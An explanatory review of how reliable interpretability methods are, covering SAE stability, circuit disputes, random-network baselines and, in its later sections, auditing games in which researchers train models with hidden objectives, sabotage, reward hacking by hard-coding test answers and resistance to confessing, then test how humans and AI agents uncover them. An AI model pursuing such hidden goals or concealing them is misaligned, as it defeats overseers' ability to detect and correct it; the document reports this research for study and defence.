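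The papers do conflict over which type of SAE is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs varied more between runs than the older type with a penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Song and colleagues found that TopK was among the most consistent types and the older type less so. They also attribute the 30% figure to the older type, although Paulo and Belrose's main SAEs were TopK. The two teams compared the types on different models and tuned them differently, so settling this would require applying both measures to the same SAEs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, from March 2026, partly does this by reporting three measures of overlap side by side.

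SAE dictionaries can differ from one another even when they recover the true features well. Song and colleagues created artificial activations from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 dictionary entries on them. The learned features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features but 0.77 with those from other runs, since each run could fill the 80 spare entries differently.

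### What the unmatched features have in common

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with about 16,000 features on GPT-2. They counted two features from different SAEs as a match if their decoder cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a feature from one SAE had a match in about 75% of the others. Most features recurred in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

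Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio the team chose to account for the unstable features' lower activity. Among the automated labels, 39% of those for unstable features mentioned substrings, compared with 11% of those for stable features. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their labels alone.

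The unstable features from different runs also lay in much the same region of activation space, even though their individual directions differed. In the months example, both sets of three features likewise cover the same circle. Two interpreters with such dictionaries would write different labels, but neither would miss a part of the model that the other found.

However, features with similar directions may have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether ablating a feature has the same effect on the output as ablating its match from another run. In a vision model, a larger share of pairs passed in layer 11 than in layer 6. It is not yet known whether the features that pass would also receive the same label.

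### Two accounts of how GPT-2 compares years

Changing the tool can alter an explanation more than changing the random initialization. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model usually gives most of its probability to numbers above 32, which are the sensible answers.

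The team patched in activations from prompts in which the start year ended in 01. A component that normally favours years after 1732 then favours years after 1701, so the model makes more mistakes. They found that attention heads carry the start year to the end of the prompt, where the last few MLP layers (the layers of neurons between the attention layers) raise the scores of later years. When they patched everything outside this circuit, the model kept 89.5% of its original preference for valid years. The combined output of the ten most important neurons in one layer roughly made the comparison, though no single neuron did.

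*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, returned to the task with a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but it learns to imitate the MLP layers instead of rebuilding activations. Each feature reads the input to one MLP layer and adds to the output of that layer and all later ones. Goodfire's transcoder had 49,152 features per layer, 16 times the number of neurons.

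The highest-ranking features again favoured larger numbers, and many were in later layers. Others had no clear counterpart in the 2023 account:

- One was active only for start years from 6 to 14 and favoured answers from about 10 to 30.
- Another favoured small numbers, which is usually the wrong direction for this task.
- A third favoured even numbers after odd start years. It was also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general.

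Goodfire was surprised that one leading feature favoured answers above 60 whatever the start year, so it would promote 62 even when the start year was 90. This is partly because a feature adds a fixed pattern of scores, and the start year can only make the whole pattern stronger or weaker. Hanna and colleagues had made the same point about neurons. Neither a feature nor a neuron can compare two years by itself, so in both accounts many units make the comparison together. The accounts differ mainly in how they divide the comparison among those units.

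That difference bears on whether the model uses a general mechanism for numerical order or looks up memorised answers, a question Hanna and colleagues left open. Features that cover only a few start years look more like a lookup table. But the transcoder has far more features than the model has neurons and is trained to keep few of them active at once, so it may have split a general mechanism into special cases.

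The two studies also differed in more than their tools. Hanna and colleagues averaged over many prompts to find important components, while Goodfire chose features using one prompt, with the start year 1711, and then selected the clearest or most interesting by hand. One would expect that prompt to yield features specialised for years around 11. Goodfire acknowledges that averaging over prompts might produce a cleaner circuit, closer to the earlier one. It also inferred what the features do from their output weights and activating texts, without ablating them, so it's unclear whether GPT-2 relies on the "opposition" feature at all.

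### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random parameters. They used a language model to label 100 features from each SAE, then calculated fuzzing scores. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but differed more in smaller models. An earlier study of one-layer models had found that such scores did separate trained networks from random ones.

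The labels for random networks can score well because they may be correct. Even a random network responds to the word "papers" in a similar way each time, so an SAE can find a feature for it. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, this regularity disappeared and the scores fell to near chance.

The labels can still suggest more than the network has learned. The label for one feature in an untrained network began by describing nouns for "people who train others". The texts that activated the feature most all contained the word "trainers", but one was about Asics shoes. Two raters who saw only the texts about people might both have accepted the label and concluded that the network had a concept of teaching.

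Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in the random networks mostly responded to only one or a few. The researchers object to treating a high average score as evidence of learned computation, but given this difference, they don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

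In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They kept the feature directions at or near their random starting values in some versions, and the encoder weights in another. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72.

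Those results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem, because the restricted SAEs could still learn. One version allowed each direction to move until its cosine with its starting value fell to 0.8. It could then have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start, which may be enough to pick up a real feature. The team's test on artificial data is stronger evidence, since they knew the true features. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

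### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity in its brain that seemed related to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

Méloux and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), argue that interpretability has a similar problem and propose a test that works with almost any tool:

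1. Apply the tool to the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Apply it in the same way to many randomised versions of the network.
3. Calculate *p* = (1 + the number of randomised versions that score at least as high) / (1 + the number of randomised versions).

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The researchers compared probes on BERT with probes on 100 random versions of it. Probes for whether a film review is positive did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer were they significantly more accurate than probes on the random versions. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, were significantly more accurate only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, since the words themselves often reveal the part of speech and a random network can pass that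 on.

Whether a result counts as a discovery depends on which parts of the comparison model the researcher randomises. In a test of whether Pythia-160M represents the locations of places, researchers kept the learned token embeddings and randomised only the later layers. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. By the last layers, the trained network did clearly better than the randomised ones, but much of the location information was already in the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings too would have made the baseline much weaker. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report which comparison they chose.

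One objection is that better tools will solve these problems without a new statistical framework. The paper argues that many improvements so far, such as limits on a probe's complexity, are themselves statistical remedies, introduced case by case. Another objection is that an explanation only has to be useful, but testing usefulness also requires a comparison, because a method may do just as well with a random network. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, which seems sensible, although the boundary is hard to enforce when papers present exploratory results as findings.

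A null test also can't distinguish between explanations that fit a trained network equally well. The paper gives the example of a network in which components A and B each copy the input, 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. One interpreter could report A as the circuit and another could report B. Each circuit reproduces the output perfectly with the other component set to 0, and preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help because both circuits are the same size.

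Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does help, because the real network then outputs 1, while an account that includes only B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the account that includes only A, which leaves the circuit with both. But in a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends presenting SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition" of a model and reporting how stable they are across random starts.

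## Disputes in which both sides accept the measurements

In the permutation dispute, one team failed to replicate part of another's evidence, and in the Othello dispute, a new kind of probe largely resolved the disagreement. Neither replication nor a new probe settles a dispute when both sides accept the numbers but disagree about what they mean. This happened in two disputes, one over patching single directions in a network's activations and the other over whether SAE features make good probes.

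### A pathway that is normally inactive

A researcher who thinks features are directions may patch only one direction of an activation. That direction can be found with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it changes the model's answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

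Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*. The value of *x* is 1 if Mary appears before John in the prompt and −1 if John appears first, but no later part of the model uses it. The value of *y* is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but if it were 1, the model would behave as if Mary came first. The activation is therefore (1, 0) on a Mary-first prompt and (−1, 0) on a John-first prompt, and the component does not affect the answer in either case.

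Patching the John-first prompt along the diagonal means copying *x* + *y* from the Mary-first prompt and leaving *x* − *y* unchanged. The sum becomes 1 and the difference stays at −1, so *x* is 0 and *y* is 1.

| What the researcher copies from the Mary-first prompt | Patched activation | Does the model act as if Mary came first? |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | no |
| *x* only | (1, 0) | no |
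| *y* only | (−1, 0) | no |
| *x* + *y*, leaving *x* − *y* unchanged | (0, 1) | yes |

A researcher who tried only the last patch would conclude that the model uses the component to determine which name came first, a conclusion Makelov and colleagues call an illusion.

### The evidence from GPT-2

They looked for the effect in the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small must track whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find a direction for the name's position in one MLP layer, which the 2022 circuit study had found to contribute little. The layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations can't affect anything later in the model. For comparison, they found a second direction in the residual stream, the running total of all the layers' outputs, which later layers take as input.

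The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names and, in brackets, the share of answers that switched to the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scored higher on average.

| What the researchers patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
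| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |

(In the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three main name mover heads do not read it.)

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP layer, patching everything slightly increases the right name's lead, while patching one direction removes almost half of it. Removing the disconnected part from that direction eliminates most of the effect, even though patching that part alone has no effect, as in the two-number example. The team also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's parameters with random ones, so the effect does not depend on anything the layer learned.

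### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". (This team includes the developers of DAS and is different from the Wu and colleagues who studied permutations.) They repeated the main experiment and got nearly the same results, with about 4% of answers switching for the MLP layer and 70% for the residual stream. They think the patches reveal facts about how the network represents information, and that a good method should be able to find them.

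They also think 4% is too low to count as finding anything, and warn that the gap in scores can be misleading. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the gap halves but the answer stays the same. GPT-2's odds were much higher than in this example, at about 33 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of the gap in scores lowers those odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial change for a single component.

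Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions that made a larger model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so Wu and colleagues argue that training may have produced a direction that only returns the other prompt's answer. The criticism is fair but does not apply to the indirect-object experiment, where Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentence templates.

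They mainly argue that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. They use a toy network from the original paper that copies its input *x* to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit, whose direction is (0, 0, 1), clearly carries the signal. Yet when Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of that direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2) remains, and patching along it has only 20% of the original effect.

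The 20% results from leaving the shortened direction at its new length, although the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Correcting this divides the effect by the squared length, 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2, which brings it back to 100%. This contradicts a footnote in the reply, according to which the correction would make the illusion look even stronger. With the correction, the third unit passes the test, but so does the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory, so in this network the test cannot be used to tell good directions from bad ones.

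The wider point behind the counterexample still holds, and Makelov and colleagues concede much of it in the original paper. In an appendix, they show that the "illusory" direction takes over the role of the third unit in rotated coordinates. They argue that GPT-2 is different because a similar rotation would mix the activations of an MLP layer with those of other components, which do different jobs. That is a reasonable judgement about which units an explanation should keep separate, but the patching results don't establish it.

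### What counts as a mechanism

The two-number example can also be read in favour of Wu and colleagues. Since *y* is half of (*x* + *y*) minus half of (*x* − *y*), one could say that the component sends the name order to the rest of the model twice, with opposite signs, and that the two signals normally cancel. Patching only *x* + *y* stops them from cancelling. This account and the one with an inactive pathway predict the same result for every patch, because they describe the same arithmetic.

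Makelov and colleagues find this reading implausible. Their analysis suggests that such a direction exists in almost any MLP layer between two communicating components, and they doubt that strong signals cancel almost exactly in all those layers. The experiment with random parameters supports them, since training could not have arranged the cancellation there. This is their best argument, but it is about which account is more natural. Running the patch again would not settle this, because it would produce another figure near 46.7%, which both accounts already explain.

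Researchers who accept the same measurements can disagree about what "mechanism" means. A pathway that ordinary inputs never activate is part of the mechanism if the term includes how the network would respond to any change in its activations, but not if it covers only what the network does on ordinary inputs. Someone who wants to steer a model might reasonably want to know about every pathway that works, while an auditor asking why the model gave a certain answer needs to know which ones it used.

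### The patching dispute since 2024

The two sides have moved closer. Geng and colleagues, in their references, list Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as an author of the 2024 conference version of the paper the reply criticised. Christopher Potts, who also co-wrote the reply, later took up a similar worry with Grant, Han and colleagues in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). They found that common interventions often produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. They warn that these activations can trigger hidden pathways, but say the harm depends on what the researcher claims to have shown.

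Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, chose the definition based on ordinary inputs and created ground truth for it by adding hidden pathways, inactive on every test prompt, to four language models. When the models chose between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, if these produced abnormal activity in individual neurons. When GPT-2 chose between "is" and "are", the figure was at most about 7%, probably because the model's own signal was easier to use.

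In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions depended on abnormal activity in individual neurons. This suggests that the most visible kind of illusion is rare on these tasks. But the check for abnormal activity detected at most 2.6% of the cases in which a planted pathway kept every neuron within its normal range, so it could miss subtler illusions even if they were common.

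Two papers from November 2026 examine how the direction is trained. One of them, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), compares every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation, which involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. In GPT-2's MLP layer, where the whole patch scored −8% and the direction 46.7%, the rest of the activation would have to contribute about −55%. Most of the direction's excess over the whole patch disappeared when they stopped rewarding DAS for larger effects. By their standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole patch.

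*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem that can occur without an inactive pathway. Suppose one direction records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, and another controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A patch that links them could make the model write "are" after "the woman", as if it chose verbs by gender. Sutter and colleagues report that DAS found such false features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Few people would say the model normally uses that link to choose verbs, so it is harder to treat every successful patch as a discovery. But Sutter and colleagues also say it is hard to define when two directions in a network operate independently.

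### SAE features as probes

The second dispute began in 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on the Alignment Forum. The team had invested heavily in SAEs and wanted to know whether these helped with a task that people outside interpretability care about, so it chose detecting harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2.

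An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may pick up accidental differences between harmful and harmless examples. The team expected a probe restricted to a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to rely on the relevant concepts and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, some with new jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's refusals). Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for something like synonyms for its words.

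The ordinary probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, meaning it scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. The best single SAE feature did worse. Probes with five or more features nearly matched the ordinary probe on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped, but probes using them still did worse than the ordinary probe.

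SAEs helped the team prepare the data. One feature that separated the two classes well seemed to respond to question marks, and from this the team learned that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too. The team notes that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs.

They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field soon and moved to other research, but still recommended them for exploring unexplained behaviour. Their reasons included the probing result, other groups' disappointing results on steering models and removing knowledge from them, and known faults in SAEs such as missing features.

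### Whether a perfect SAE would have won

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks accepted the results but argued that the experiment tested the wrong hypothesis. In his view, it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. He reasoned that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe using a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe.

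A perfect dictionary might, for example, have separate features for weapons, poisons, fraud, stalking and many other dangers, but none for harmful intent in general. A probe limited to five features would miss some kinds of harmful request, while an ordinary probe could combine information about all of them. The ordinary probe's better performance would then not be evidence about the dictionary's quality.

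A member of the team answered that people who justify SAEs by their usefulness should expect them to help with important tasks such as detecting harmful intent. The team member would have accepted a slightly worse score, but took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. The team was less certain in the original post, which says they had become "a lot more confused" about whether even an ideal SAE should beat ordinary probes on unfamiliar data.

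Marks's objection is convincing for the probes with few features, but it doesn't apply to another of the team's measurements. They trained probes on the activations as reconstructed by the SAE, without limiting the probes to a few features. These scored 0.048 lower than probes on the original activations for unfamiliar prompts, and 0.039 lower with the SAE trained further on chat. Since a complete decomposition would have lost nothing, this is modest but direct evidence that these SAEs left out relevant information.

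The remaining disagreement is about what a decomposition is for. The team judged SAEs by whether they improve on simpler methods. Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when nobody has labelled data that isolates the problem, and prefers tests in which a person decides which features a classifier may use. In one such test, Marks and colleagues made a classifier of people's professions ignore gender by removing features related to gender, without using examples that separated gender from profession. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well in this test. Another participant in the discussion doubted that researchers would often lack the labelled data they needed, since they could usually create it.

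Repeating the harmful-intent experiment would not settle this, because Marks never doubted that the ordinary probe did better. A better SAE that matched the probe would not settle it either. If even a perfect dictionary can do worse than a probe, doing well doesn't show that a dictionary is good. It may just happen to have a single good feature for harmful requests.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on a more modest description of SAEs. One team member compared them to clustering algorithms, which group data usefully without revealing its true categories, and Marks largely agreed. Researchers have continued to train and label SAEs throughout 2026, but there is still no agreement on which tasks should decide whether SAEs are worth the effort.

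## Four teams searching one model for a hidden objective

The disputes over patching and SAE probes lasted partly because nobody knew, independently of the tools, what the models were doing. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic removed that uncertainty by training a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the team that could only converse with the model failed. Four teams are too few to show how much of the difference in results came from access, skill or luck. In later exercises, researchers used AI agents as investigators and could repeat the search hundreds of times.

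### One objective and four teams

The exercise comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want that behavior.

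According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a monthly digest of research papers, researchers taught the model that reward models have 52 preferences, all of them invented, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these, and it also acted on the other five. A team that noticed the model's preference for chocolate still had to work out the objective behind it.

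| Team | What it could use | Found the objective? | Evidence that led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | Model's parameters, sample of training data, SAEs | yes | SAE features related to reward models' preferences |
| One team | Model's parameters, sample of training data | yes | The model's continuation after the team wrote the start of a private plan for it |
| One team | Conversation only | no | |

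The two teams with SAEs found the relevant features quickly. Marks told a reporter that such audits took people "a few days". VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the fourth team failed despite extensive efforts.

### What three successes can show

Most interpretability studies have neither ground truth nor several interpreters working separately, but this exercise had both. Three teams reached the same correct answer using two different kinds of evidence. This is good evidence that the finding did not depend on who was looking, at least among teams that could do more than talk to the model.

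The comparison between kinds of access is much weaker. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the conversation-only team. A method that works half the time would also succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time, so two successes with SAEs are little evidence of how reliable SAEs are. Only one team had to rely on conversation, so the effect of its members' skill can't be separated from the effect of their lack of access.

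Even the successes with SAEs may have depended partly on the training data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, point out that the SAE in the original exercise was trained on the same documents that taught the model about the invented preferences. If the texts the teams read to interpret the SAE's features included those documents, reading them was close to searching the training data.

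The replication used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a standard SAE that had not been trained on the documents. Among the 20 most active features, the researchers found one that responded when the model acted on an invented preference. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and also to text about machine learning. An investigator who relied on its usual label could easily have overlooked it. The researchers already knew the answer when they picked out the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know.

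The four teams also examined only one model, which had a hidden objective, so the exercise could not measure false alarms. In a smaller game in January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues mixed two benign models with three they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to conceal the sabotage (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). Sam Bowman, who also does this job in Anthropic's real audits, audited the models with two hours and the results of about 2,100 automated test conversations.

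Bowman classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each saboteur was sabotaging and less than 50% confidence that each benign model was. In its summary and average scores, the automated auditor singled out only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the sabotage in individual conversations almost every time, but lost this evidence when summarising thousands of them. Bowman had the same records and found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

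### Many copies of one investigator

AI agents can play the same auditing game repeatedly because each copy starts without knowing the answer, while people know it after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an agent that could chat with the model from the four-team exercise, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts.

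All the copies had the same skill and access, so the 13% that succeeded differed from the 87% that failed only by luck in which idea they pursued. Four attempts would all fail 57% of the time, and anyone who saw only those four failures might conclude that the tools were useless.

The agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined the findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers report that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. They had also used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated the figures. The agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, so a tool that helps agents may not help a human team as much.

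### Success rates by tool

A single model can also happen to suit a particular tool. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or expressing scepticism about AI regulation. Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from documents that describe it and two from conversations that demonstrate it. In each pair, one model was trained more effectively not to confess.

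The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end of each attempt it submitted up to ten guesses, and another AI system judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. With each tool, it made 16 attempts on each of the 56 models, so each single-tool figure in the table is based on 896 attempts.

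| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the investigator began, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

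The top three tools do not look inside the model. Their advantage came from the helper, a second AI system that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers at once. Without it, the three tools were no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or change activations helped only on the easier models. On models that had learned from documents and had the less effective training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the more effective training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs helped little on any type of model overall, though they helped with some behaviours. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 of 16 with SAEs, and 15 of 16 with each of two tools that had a helper.

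These results apply to particular versions of the tools. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced the honesty steering with a version derived from new example texts. On two groups of document-trained models, the new version roughly doubled the investigator's discovery rate, from 42% to 44% without steering to 83% to 91% with it, while the original version lowered the rate to between 35% and 39%.

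*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports 59% for an add-on that trains models to describe what they have learned, and 53% for the next-best method. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for plain-text continuation, only one point below the add-on.

### When good evidence does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained the answer, without involving the investigator. Some tools that did well on this check did not help the investigator. They call this a tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

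Investigators often left a tool unused. In two thirds of the attempts that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it.

A tool could also draw the investigator away from a better approach. Agents that read summaries of automated conversations questioned the target about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often claimed faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads.

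The remaining problem was how the agents interpreted the evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. SAEs revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the answer, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the agents reported sycophancy, a more familiar fault.

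The last two cases resemble the labelling problems in earlier studies, where interpreters saw informative texts but chose a description that was too broad or too familiar. Unlike in those studies, we can tell which description was wrong because the behaviour was planted. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same evidence. The paper concludes that additions such as the helper matter as much as the underlying tool, though this may become less true as agents become more capable.

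### Whether asking would have been enough

If an investigator could have learned the answer by asking the model, success with an interpretability tool is weak evidence for the tool. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* with 720 small models that had each learned a hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions. Every input had ten fields, and each rule used between one and four of them. A rule might be to say yes when logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

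Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, others learned to give a false rule based on unrelated fields, and some received no training in explaining their rule. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest. In some conditions, it also saw the output of one tool or the model's own explanation.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can improve the best possible predictions:

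gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the information about the model's decisions that the tool adds to what the investigator already has, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most ten percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule fully and truthfully, *I* is zero and no tool can help.

In the experiment, asking the model to explain its decisions worked at least as well as any tool when the explanations were truthful. When the explanations were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each field affects the decision raised accuracy by three to five points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input, which an investigator could already see.

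### Planted behaviours as ground truth

Planting a behaviour in a model does not guarantee that the model reliably shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a preregistered check of 13 AuditBench models, of which only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and the lower confidence limit on its lead over an unmodified model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues had used a lower bar, finding that all 56 of their main models showed their behaviours more strongly than the original model did. An investigator who misses a behaviour that the model rarely shows may not have misread the evidence.

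The scoring can also be unfair in the other direction, because the original model may have had quirks that nobody planted, and an investigator who correctly reports one gets no credit. This limits what we can conclude about an investigator who fails the benchmark, but it should matter less for comparisons between tools, because every tool is tested on the same models.

It is less clear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours will help with natural ones. For *Would this change your answer?*, a study that Marks supervised, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The parameter names "max" and "min" had apparently misled the model, which made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers changed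 the names to "a" and "b".

An AI investigator then had to predict whether such edits would change a behaviour. SAEs and two tools that describe activations in words did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours. The result was the same with AI investigators from three companies, so it probably isn't due to how one model interprets the tools' output.

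Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier because they leave traces an investigator can look for, such as an active concept that nobody in the conversation has mentioned. In the randomNum case, the cause was already in the prompt, but it was hard to recognise as the cause. For edits that did change a behaviour, the causal link appeared in one tool's output only 0.6% of the time. The study excluded patching and steering, which would have come close to running the experiment whose result the investigator was supposed to predict.

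## Radiologists reading the same images

The teams in the auditing exercises could check their answers because someone had planted the behaviour. Radiologists often learn the answer later, when a biopsy or several years of follow-up shows whether a patient had cancer. Since the 1940s, researchers have found that experienced radiologists disagree with one another and, somewhat less often, with their own earlier readings. A shared vocabulary has not removed the disagreement. Having several people read each image helps, but how much depends on why they disagree.

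### Chest X-rays in the 1940s

In the mid-1940s, US health officials were screening large groups of people for tuberculosis and wanted to know whether smaller X-ray films worked as well as the standard size. Carl Birkelo and colleagues X-rayed everyone in a Veterans' Administration institution on four kinds of film. Five experts met several times to agree on terms and then read all four sets independently. Two to three months later, they read the standard set again.

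*Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) reported that one expert picked out fewer than 60 of the 1,256 standard films as suggesting tuberculosis, while another picked out 100. The experts were also inconsistent with themselves. When reader N read the standard films twice, the first reading missed 22% of the cases that N called positive on the second. N missed a similar share, between 24% and 30%, of the 59 suspicious cases found on the standard films when reading each of the other kinds of film. Most of the apparent difference between films was therefore N's own inconsistency, and the other readers did not agree with N on which alternative film was best.

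Someone who compares two interpretability tools using one rater's labels has the same problem. They can't tell how much of the difference in labels comes from the tools unless the rater also repeats the task with the same tool.

Yerushalmy had no independent record of who had tuberculosis and called the problem "a vicious circle", since finding the sick people required one of the methods under test. A case therefore counted as positive if at least three of the five experts had called it positive on the standard film. There were 61 such cases, and a majority of the experts missed 10% of them on each of the other three kinds of film. This rule made the comparison between films fairer, but a harmless shadow that misled three experts still counted as disease.

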